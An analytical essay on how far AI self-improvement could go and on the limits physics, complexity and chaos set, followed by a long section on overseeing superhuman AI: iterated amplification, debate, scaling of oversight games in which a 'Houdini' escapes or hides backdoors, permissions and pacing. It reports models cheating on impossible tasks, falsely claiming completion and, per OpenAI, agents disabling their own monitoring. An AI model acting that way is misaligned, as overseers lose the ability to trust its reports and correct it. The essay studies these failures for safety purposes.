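Earlier forecasts were far more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute growth would speed up threefold by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Those who expect diminishing returns can also cite the NanoGPT contest, in which agents quickly found a few improvements and then gained little from further spending.

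### Gains only where success can be scored

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies that this would quickly produce superintelligence in every field. Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise. A model can learn programming from examples of the work because the internet contains a vast amount of code. But the internet mostly contains descriptions and advice about negotiating a deal or running a company, rather than examples. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

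Reed argues that better algorithms, even if they learned from far fewer examples, couldn't help where no examples exist. Simulation has a similar problem, because researchers sealed inside a data centre could not tell whether their simulated customers behaved like real ones. Some of the necessary information, such as what people will buy, doesn't exist until somebody offers them the product. Without it, AI would improve its test scores but not its ability. Reed cites evidence that, on one coding benchmark, the human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

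Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which determine its value to the economy. The loop needs only narrow abilities, so it could accelerate for years and produce extraordinary mathematics and software while AI remained mediocre at messier work. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited effective compute might not make current systems good at tasks where nobody can score the results automatically.

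This seems to be the strongest argument against a rapid rise in every ability, but it depends on AI staying out of the wider economy. Companies already use agents for real work, and if they share the results with developers, those agents supply the practice that Reed considers necessary. The best score on the index of freelance projects also doubled in one generation of models, so AI is improving at least at some work that people have to judge. Gains outside mathematics and software may come later and more slowly, at a pace that depends on how quickly clients, patients and markets respond.

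### What a plateau would leave in place

If the loop stalled, existing models could still keep getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues call this outcome "Cognitive Industrialization". They expect that even if the best models never improve again, the mental work today's AI can do will become a commodity, with many suppliers selling much the same service. If costs kept falling fourfold each year, the same work would be about a thousand times cheaper after five years.

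At that price, almost anyone could repeat projects that only a large company can afford now. Genewein and colleagues mention one in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. A small charity could have AI check its software just as thoroughly, or have thousands of worker equivalents read its case files overnight.

At such a plateau, AI could multiply the amount of work done, but not improve the quality of the thinking behind it. People would have to do the tasks that AI still could not, and those tasks would become the bottleneck. A hospital could have a model read each scan a thousand times for a few cents, but if the model could not recognise a rare tumour, all thousand readings would probably miss it.

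## Limits set by physics, logic and prediction

A plateau caused by a shortage of chips or ideas might end when someone finds a better method. Other limits would hold for any system. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds: fundamental physics, real time, physical manipulation, ignorance, complexity and logic. Real time limits how quickly experiments can be done. Physical manipulation is a limit because building things takes time and energy, and because some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically out of reach. Ignorance is a limit partly because every measurement has finite precision. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that, even with this list, it is hard to predict whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. Some of these limits are also much further above one person's capability than others.

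### Energy and heat

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure behind the older estimate of worker equivalents, each operation uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts and performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed.

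| | Joules per operation | Headroom if an operation erases 1 bit | Headroom if it erases 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.8 powers of ten | 3.8 powers of ten |
| H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.4 powers of ten | 5.4 powers of ten |

The last column is more realistic for a chip, because multiplying two numbers takes many small steps that each discard information. Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information. A computer that never discarded information could in theory use less energy, but nobody has built a useful one.

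Energy per worker is a better comparison than energy per operation. OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents of 2025 would draw about 340 megawatts, or 48 watts for each of the estimated 7 million worker equivalents. That is close to a brain's 20 watts, but the number of workers is so uncertain that the figure could be anywhere from 1 to 840 watts. With 5.4 orders of magnitude of headroom, the power that runs one brain could eventually run roughly 100,000 worker equivalents.

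Energy therefore doesn't rule out a million times one person's labour, which would take 48 megawatts even on 2025 hardware. But expanding OpenAI's whole fleet a millionfold, to 7 trillion workers at 48 watts each, would take about 17 times as much power as humanity now uses from all sources. Chips a thousand times as efficient would reduce that to about a tenth of the world's electricity.

Two other physical limits are too remote to matter here, because a computer would overheat long before it came near either. Bremermann's limit, which comes from quantum mechanics, allows a kilogram of matter to process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. For a computer with the mass of a brain, that is 35 powers of ten above the brain's estimated speed. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a region of a given size and energy. For something with the size and mass of a brain, the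 bound is about 10⁴² bits, while the brain's connections probably store around 10¹⁵ bits.

### The speed of light

Light takes a third of a microsecond to cross a 100-metre data centre, or half a microsecond through glass fibre. A processor running at 2 billion cycles a second goes through 1,000 cycles in that half-microsecond. Chips at opposite ends of the building can't work in step, so engineers have to divide a model so that most communication is between nearby chips.

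Brains have the same problem, and their signals are much slower. The fastest nerve impulses travel at about 100 metres a second and cross a brain in 1.5 milliseconds. That is about 3,000 times as long as light in fibre takes to cross the data centre. If a machine's thoughts needed as many crossings as a person's, a machine that thought 100 times as fast as a person could be up to 3 kilometres wide, and one that thought a million times as fast could be up to 30 centimetres wide.

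That machine would do the work of a million people and, on 2025 hardware, give off 48 megawatts of heat in a space the size of an oven. Chips a thousand times as efficient would reduce the heat to 48 kilowatts, which is less than a modern rack of AI chips produces, though in a much smaller space. The known laws of physics therefore allow a machine to run at a million times human speed, but no existing hardware can do it.

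Distance also limits how closely a fast collective can cooperate. A message takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world by fibre. To a mind running at 100 times human speed, the wait would seem like 10 seconds. At a million times human speed, it would seem like 28 hours, so copies on different continents would have to work together the way people do by letter.

### Problems that grow exponentially

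Suppose a planner must make n yes-or-no choices that satisfy a long list of rules. Computer scientists call this problem satisfiability, or 3-SAT if no rule involves more than three choices. A brute-force search tries all 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. A machine that tests 10¹⁵ combinations a second can handle 74 choices in a year. With 100 times the compute, it can handle 81. With a million times the compute, it can handle 94, which is 20 more than the original machine, because a million is about 2²⁰.

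Better algorithms slow the exponential growth but don't remove it. The best general methods for 3-SAT before October 2026 needed roughly 1.31ⁿ steps for n variables, so a million times the compute let them handle about 51 more variables, compared with 20 more when trying every combination.

Many computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which claims that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. Cook (2026) explains it for a general audience in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 with algorithms whose running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the consequences are modest, because an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, is still plausible and supports most of the same conclusions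 about other problems. If true, this hypothesis rules out, for example, a general method that needs only about 2^(n^0.9) steps, which for 1,000 choices would be 2⁵⁰¹ instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

The refutation has no practical effect. Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's algorithm in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, but estimates that it would still overtake the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. No algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's could do so below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so nobody could write down a problem of either size. OpenAI's algorithm falls outside that class, but its main version is no different from exhaustive search until the problem has at least 2^(10.9 billion) variables.

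Some searches would take more energy than any machine could get. Testing every combination of 256 yes-or-no choices, and erasing one bit per test at room temperature, would take 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun will give off about 10⁴⁴ joules in its lifetime. A superintelligence would therefore have no more hope than a person of solving a problem this large with no structure to exploit, such as guessing a well-made 256-bit encryption key.

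### How often the worst case matters

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that most real decisions involve a similar explosion of possibilities. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player would have to consider 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences to be sure of choosing the best move. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Heylighen concludes that no growth in computing power could make exhaustive search possible.

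That is correct, but exhaustive search is a poor standard for judging ability. With a million times the compute, a chess program that checks every sequence of moves could look only four moves further ahead. Chess programs still far surpass every person because they ignore nearly all of those sequences. Heylighen accepts that language models similarly avoid the explosion of possibilities by learning which continuations are plausible.

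In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues that computational complexity need not prevent a more capable agent from gaining a large advantage. He disputes every step of the opposing argument, made by critics such as Ramez Naam, that most important problems are exponentially hard, so even the best possible agent could solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals and would gain little from doing so. Proofs of hardness usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, while practical users can accept a good approximation or exploit the structure of their own problem. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard hard problem, but researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly and found a tour of 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one.

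The example is also evidence against artificial systems exceeding one person's capability by very large multiples. If a tour is already within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, no intelligence can shorten it by more than that. Approximation makes hard problems manageable for people with ordinary computers too, and their solutions can be so close to optimal that a superintelligence could improve them only slightly.

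Gwern answers that small advantages can have large consequences, particularly in contests. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, which gives it an expected score of 94% in a single game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a delivery company with a 2% profit margin could double its profit by cutting its costs by 2%. But it would still deliver the same number of parcels, so its useful output would not increase.

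An agent can also avoid a hard problem. Intelligence agencies rarely break strong encryption by trying every key. Gwern lists alternatives that the American NSA has used, including bugged hardware, stolen keys and flaws in the surrounding software. Computational complexity makes a hundredfold or millionfold increase in the size of the largest unstructured problem a system can solve by brute force infeasible, but it sets no comparable limit on how often the system achieves its goals.

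### What no program can decide or prove

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every case. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first one on its own code and then does the opposite of the result, so the result would be wrong.

The theorem rules out a universal method, but people can still settle particular cases. Mathematicians can write a program that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Nobody knew whether that program would stop until the proof of November 2026 showed that it never will.

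Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof from those axioms. One of these statements amounts to the claim that the axioms are consistent. A mathematician or a machine can add an axiom and prove more, but some true statements will still have no proof from the new set.

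These theorems also apply to people, at least if a computer could in principle simulate what a brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose is a well-known dissenter. Genewein and colleagues mention his proposal that consciousness may depend on undiscovered physics that no computer can reproduce. Unless something like that is true, logic gives people no advantage over machines. Logic also doesn't limit how many times more capable than a person a system could be, because a system could prove a million times as many useful theorems as a person and still leave infinitely many unproved.

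### The best possible learner

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, is the nearest thing to a formal ceiling on intelligence. It starts with the same environments and weights as that measure. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores when the information is likely to be useful later and stops exploring when it has learned enough.

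A simplified version shows why even an ideal learner needs evidence. Suppose a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes follows a fixed rule, and the shortest program for that rule is 100 bits long. The learner gives each program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and predicts the outcome with the most combined weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining weight. The true program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and never loses it, so the learner makes at most 100 mistakes. A person who made 10,000 mistakes before finding the rule would have made at least 100 times as many as the ideal learner.

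No computer can run AIXI. Some of the programs it considers never produce their next output, and because of the halting problem, no general method can identify them all. Researchers can approximate AIXI from below, but the search in a brute-force approximation grows exponentially, as it does in 3-SAT. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs, so a million times the compute extends the search by only about 20 bits. Genewein and colleagues consider such methods more interesting in theory than in practice.

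AIXI has the best average performance over all environments, but a specialised system can beat it on a particular set of tasks. Because AIXI is not computable, the environments it considers also can't include one that contains another agent like itself, though recent extensions of the theory address this. The theory proves that learning has an upper limit, but it gives no estimate of how far below that limit people are.

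### Forecasting a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If the error starts at ε₀ and doubles every d days, after t days it is

ε(t) = ε₀ · 2^(t/d)

A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting ε(T) equal to Δ gives the forecast horizon:

T = d · log₂(Δ/ε₀)

If errors double every d days, making the initial measurement M times as precise extends the forecast by d · log₂(M) days. With a doubling time of two days, a hundredfold improvement in precision adds 13 days and a millionfold improvement adds 40. If the initial error falls with the square root of the number of independent measurements, a million times as many measurements would add only 20 days. Sotala likewise writes that for many kinds of prediction, a longer horizon needs exponentially more measurements.

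Even these figures overstate how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. Errors in small features such as individual storm clouds double within hours and then spread to larger features, so measuring in finer detail extends the forecast by less each time. Many meteorologists think day-to-day forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks, however good the instruments and computers are.

Hurricane forecasts in 2026 show how much prediction can still improve within such a limit. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's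 official ones. These results are consistent, because if errors in a storm's path double about every two days, a 30% smaller error amounts to one extra day of lead time.

The AI models start from much the same observations as the older ones but extended lead time by a factor of 1.5, so the earlier forecasts had not reached the limit set by those observations. An extra day may save many lives during an evacuation, but the mathematics of chaos gives no reason to expect a hundredfold increase in lead time.

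### Uncertainty about people

Heylighen agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that many outcomes in societies and markets involve uncertainty that better reasoning can't remove. Crime statistics can show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system could predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody records the feelings and circumstances that determine it.

A perfect forecaster might score only slightly better than a person. Suppose the best possible use of all available information gives an event a 70% chance. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.42 on such events. A person who says 60% will average 0.44, only 0.02 worse than the best possible average.

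The difference looks much larger if it can compound. Suppose the better forecaster can repeatedly bet on such events at odds that imply a 60% chance, and stakes a quarter of their money each time. Their money would typically grow by about 2.2% per bet, which is a hundredfold after 213 bets and a millionfold after 640. In practice, other people would stop taking the bets or adjust the odds long before that. Irreducible uncertainty therefore limits forecast accuracy much more strictly than it limits what someone can gain from the forecasts.

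A system that can influence events also has less need to predict them. *Complexity no Bar to AI* repeats a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Nobody can predict ten minutes in advance which way a broom balanced on a hand will lean, but a person can keep it upright by correcting each small tilt before it grows. A bank with good locks doesn't need to predict who will try to rob it.

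A hundredfold improvement in precision adds only a fixed number of days to a forecast, but a control system that reacts 100 times as fast can stabilise something whose errors double 100 times as quickly. It also needs the means to intervene, and faster reactions alone won't steer a hurricane. In business or war, other agents are also trying to control the result, and Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner could lose a game that started from an unfair position.

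### Ceilings below the physical ones

These limits allow a hundredfold gain in speed or in the number of workers, and both could in principle grow a millionfold. A millionfold gain in speed would need far more efficient hardware, packed into a very small space. Forecasting the weather even a hundred times further ahead looks impossible. For most work, though, the limits of physics and logic are too distant or too general to show how large a gain is possible.

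Limits lower than the physical ones could matter sooner. Ord notes that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best intelligence the same chips could support. He also lists gaps in the training data, the obstacle that Reed describes. An intelligence explosion could stall before reaching any of these limits because of weaknesses in the AI that starts it. Ord therefore criticises discussions that assume it would end in something omniscient or perfectly rational.

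He also proposes a ceiling on resources, because our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow. But the Sun's output could power about 8 × 10²⁴ worker equivalents at 48 watts each, so a shortage of stars would not limit the first millionfold gain.

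## Overseeing systems far more capable than the overseer

Physical limits would allow one person to command a million worker equivalents, but that person could not read everything they wrote. At Epoch AI's rate for human thought, a person takes in about 240,000 tokens in a working day. A million agents working at human pace write 240 billion tokens a day, so one overseer can read a millionth of their output. If the agents run 50 times as fast, the share falls to one part in 50 million.

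Reading a random sample of reports works well for finding common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. Suppose the million agents work at human pace and file a billion 240-token reports a day, of which the overseer reads 1,000. If 1% of reports contain an error, the sample will include about ten of them. If only one report reveals an act of sabotage, the overseer has a one-in-a-million chance of reading it. Another AI could choose which reports the overseer sees, but it would have to hold back all but one in a million, and the overseer would then depend on its judgement.

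### Too much to read, too fast to stop, too hard to judge

AI reviewers can help with the volume of code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

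Speed is a separate problem. If an agent runs at 50 times human speed and its overseer goes home for 16 hours, the agent does 800 hours of work, or 20 working weeks, in that time. An operator can make agents ask for approval before any step they can't undo, but answering the requests could take many people. If a million such agents each asked once for every eight hours' worth of human work, they would send 50 million requests in eight hours. At 36 seconds per request, it would take 62,500 people to keep up.

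More staff and a reliable off switch don't help an overseer who can't tell good work from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its main example is judging whether a new AI is safe. Researchers can't give the AI a chance to cause a disaster and see what happens, so they have to rely on indirect tests and decide how much those prove.

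Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that training AI systems on human approval makes their errors harder to catch. Suppose a model makes 90 obvious errors and ten subtle ones. If reviewers penalise every error they notice, training may remove the 90 and leave the ten. The model would then make fewer errors, but reviewers would catch none of them. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. One example is an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

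Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but an overseer who doesn't know whether a task is possible has a much harder job.

### Iterated amplification

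*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a way to multiply a person's ability while keeping that person's judgement in charge. A person who can't answer a hard question alone might be able to answer it with several AI assistants. Developers then train the AI to match the team's answers, which gives the person better assistants for harder questions.

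In their version, four processes run side by side:

1. A person, H, takes a question and splits it into sub-questions. Copies of the current model, X, answer these, and H combines the results into a final answer.
2. Developers train a second model, H′, on records of these sessions, so that it learns how the person splits questions and combines answers.
3. H′ takes the person's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
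4. Developers train X to produce those final answers directly, without splitting anything.

At first X answers at random, so the person works without its help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. The person can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those too, and the process repeats with harder questions. The person keeps providing new examples because X's answers change as it improves.

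The team can, in effect, grow very large. If the person splits a question into ten, and each of those into ten more, down to six levels, the bottom level has a million sub-questions and the whole tree has 1,111,111 questions. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 93 working years. But nobody has to run the whole tree, because once X has learned to imitate a five-level tree, the person needs only ten answers from X to get the result of a six-level tree.

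Christiano and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Waiting to see which works better could take ten years. The person would instead ask for comparisons of cost, usefulness and risk, and copies of X would break these into smaller parts, such as construction costs or the needs of particular groups of passengers. The person decides how much weight to give each consideration, and X is supposed to learn those values along with the skill.

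The copies don't have to work together efficiently, or even at the same time. If ten of them did only 10% better than one, X could still learn from the difference. If every round of training added 10%, a hundredfold gain would take 49 rounds and a millionfold gain would take 145, though the gains might not stay that large.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, lists conditions that seem necessary for it to work. Training and combining many copies into a team must both preserve the person's aims. The method also needs at least some people who, with enough time and enough assistants as intelligent as themselves, could solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. This last assumption is very strong, and it would be false if some discoveries need a single mind to hold more in view than any person can.

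### What happened when people split questions

Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five small computational problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A model trained this way learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. The results show that the training can work, but a fixed program split the questions, so they don't show whether people can split real problems.

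*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied a simplified version of iterated amplification to books, which are easier to divide than most problems, and split the text in a fixed way. Training started with the smallest pieces, and models trained on those helped people judge the higher-level summaries.

Arguments have proved harder to check. Ought (2020), a non-profit research group, tested whether people could judge a claim about a film review without reading the review. One expert built a tree of supporting claims and quotations, and another added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the method accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to hold.

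Across 49 claims, judges were 55% accurate when they saw only the claim, 65% with one level of argument and 69% with two. Ought chose the cut-off for accepting a step separately for each depth after seeing the results, and accuracy with two levels fell as low as 55% under other settings. Judges often failed to notice missing evidence because each step they saw looked reasonable. Some claims depended on the tone of a whole paragraph, which a short quotation couldn't convey.

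Programmers had similar trouble in a 2018 experiment in which each volunteer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed it to a stranger. They solved four of 40 problems, but many of the problems received only a few turns, so the low success rate is weak evidence of what practised teams could do. A single-line bug in one problem is better evidence of the difficulty. It survived to the end of a chain of 41 people because finding it required understanding the whole program, which no one had time to do in ten minutes.

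Splitting a problem into steps can help a great deal and still fail on deep problems. The research group EleutherAI gave nested arithmetic problems to GPT-3, an early language model. Working in steps raised its accuracy from 15% to 66% on the shallowest problems, but from 1.6% to only 17% on those with three levels of nesting.

### When errors travel up the tree

In a tree of 1.1 million answers, even very rare mistakes will occur somewhere. Whether they matter depends on how often a wrong sub-answer makes the answer above it wrong. Suppose each answer has a 0.1% chance of containing a new mistake, and each wrong sub-answer makes the answer above it wrong with probability q. Every answer above the bottom level draws on ten others, so the rate of inherited errors is multiplied by about 10q with each level up.

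If q is 5%, errors tend to die out as sub-answers are combined, and the final answer is wrong about 0.2% of the time. If q is 20%, the final answer is wrong about 11% of the time. If every wrong sub-answer makes the answer built from it wrong, the final answer is almost certain to be wrong. The people or models combining the answers therefore have to catch, or be unaffected by, at least nine in ten wrong sub-answers.

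Voting can reduce new mistakes, as it did in the million-step run by Meyerson and colleagues, but it is harder to use on questions with no single right answer, such as which transit design serves a city best.

Recent evidence on how well people catch a model's mistakes is discouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether an agent's plan was safe. Unaided groups of three were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78% of the time.

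AI help made people worse at correcting the AI's mistakes. On questions Sonnet got wrong when working alone, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, compared with only 20.6% for groups that saw Sonnet's three best answers. In another version, Google's Gemini split each task, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to people. Accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong when working alone fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In both versions, people did better with help on questions the model got right, which hid much of the drop in the overall averages.

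Shi and colleagues did not set up the comparison to isolate the effect of the help. On one dataset, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. A better design might leave them more to do. Still, people who accept most wrong suggestions are far from catching nine in ten.

Even correct sub-answers can lead to a wrong conclusion if their uncertainties are related. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in 10 billion. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they all mislead is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of splitting up oversight have no good solution to this problem. The problem may be worse for research done by AI than for research done by humans, because copies of a model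 share training and blind spots.

Some problems may be impossible to divide into parts. A general method of oversight must handle every important sub-question, and one that nobody can divide or judge whole may be enough to ruin the answer. Markets and assembly lines do show that people can divide a great deal of work among workers who each understand only a small part. Christiano and colleagues reply that human organisations often far outperform individuals, despite office politics and conflicting interests that copies of a model would not have. That is a good reason to expect the method to extend what a person can oversee, but it doesn't show that the method could do this without limit.

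### How oversight fares as the gap widens

Iterated amplification is one form of *scalable oversight*, in which weaker overseers, often with AI help, judge the work of stronger systems. Debate is another form, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope the judge will find it easier to recognize a flaw that an opponent has pointed out than to find it alone.

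In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well such methods work as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". They paired many models of different strengths and gave each model separate ratings as Guard and Houdini, using the formula for chess ratings. They then compared these with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

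"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that a model's ability at a game stays flat until the model understands the rules, rises with general ability, and flattens again once play is nearly perfect. A simple counting game confirmed this pattern. For four oversight games, the paper fits lines to the ratings and calculates how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini (the system being overseen) had a general rating 400 points above that of the Guard (the overseer), a lead that means winning about ten votes for every one lost.

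| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify and vote out a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate had the highest success rate of the four. But that rate was 51.7%, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. The paper itself addresses a narrower question, and finds that debate helps a weak judge reward a stronger model's answers more accurately than reading the answers alone or hearing a single AI argue for one of them.

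The success rates in the table already assume the best possible use of *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Nesting helps when the overseer's task is the easier one, but lowers the success rate when neither side has a head start. Suppose the Guard's task is easy enough to give it an 800-point head start, and the Houdini is 800 points stronger. Oversight in one step succeeds half the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 97% of the time, and all four succeed 88% of the time. If neither side has a head start and the gap is 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

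The games differed in how much each side gained from greater ability. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped attackers more than auditors, though mainly because stronger models' backdoors worked more often rather than because they were better hidden.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, because Engels and colleagues extrapolated them from fitted lines, the models were only role-playing a deceiver, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The study also measured only single steps of oversight, but in a real chain a mistake at one step could cause another. Still, oversight succeeded less often as the capability gap grew in all four games, and none of these simplifications seems likely to have created that pattern by itself.

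Faster AI development also means more chances for oversight to fail each year. If people need a new round of oversight for every generation of AI, and each round has a 10% chance of permanent failure, the chance that they are still in control falls to half after about 6.6 generations. That takes a little over three years if a new generation arrives every six months, and less than seven months if one arrives every month.

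### Limiting what a system can do

Experts disagree about whether people could keep control of a superintelligence. Engels and colleagues write that Alan Turing and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton regard loss of control as the default outcome, whereas Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers the risk negligible. They cite an estimate of 10% to 20% from Amodei. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes the basic argument for worry, that present methods of making AI behave well depend on human supervision, which people won't be able to provide reliably for superhuman models. It concludes that nobody has solved the problem, but doesn't claim that the problem is hopeless.

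Others focus less on judging a system's work and more on limiting what it can do. Luuk argues that a system's impact depends on its intelligence, knowledge and control, where control means the actions its permissions and tools allow. Even a brilliant system can do little without access to a laboratory, a bank account or the internet. Luuk therefore recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, keeping dangerous knowledge from them, and requiring separate approval for important actions.

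Compulsory approvals sharply reduced a capable system's advantage in Luuk's simulations, but Luuk modelled them only as delays that the system couldn't avoid. The simulations therefore show how much a checkpoint could slow such a system, but not whether the person at the checkpoint would recognise a dangerous request. Luuk accepts that the protection is weaker where everything happens on computers, and suggests adding physical steps there.

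An agent may also weaken the limits placed on it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed several cases of its agents misbehaving, including some in which they interfered with safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Such cases are a good reason to put permissions and monitoring where the agent can't change them, though they don't show that agents will escape every restriction.

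*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that agents suggest changes and automatic checks handle as many as possible, while accountable people rule only on changes to important decisions or to the agreements between parts of a system. This works only if changes that need a ruling are extremely rare. If a million agents make a billion changes a day and one in a million needs a ruling, one person working an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each. If one in 100 million does, the person has 48 minutes. A person or an AI also has to recognise which changes need a ruling.

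Restricting access seems most useful where a system can do valuable work with little access. An AI that proves theorems needs only a way to send its proofs to a checker. An AI that runs a company has to spend money, sign contracts and persuade people, and each permission that makes it more useful also makes it harder to contain. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank the leading methods of scalable oversight for work whose results a computer can't check, because much of the evidence is theoretical or comes from mathematics and programming.

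### Slowing the loop and keeping people in charge

If AI improves faster than oversight, another option is to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) adds proposals for legislation, including one that would make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next.

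Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The company is also delaying the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

How fast AI could improve itself depends heavily on the length of the wait. Suppose each generation is twice as good at AI research as the last, and building it takes no time apart from the wait. A 90-day wait would limit growth to about 17-fold a year and a 60-day wait to 68-fold, but a 14-day wait would allow about 70 million-fold. Real models take months to build, so even a 90-day wait would slow today's development only moderately. The wait would matter more if AI shortened the other steps. A company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a much stronger model.

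Waiting helps only if overseers have good tests to run in the meantime. A hundred people reading every day for 60 days would get through 1.4 billion tokens. A million agents at human pace write that many in less than three minutes.

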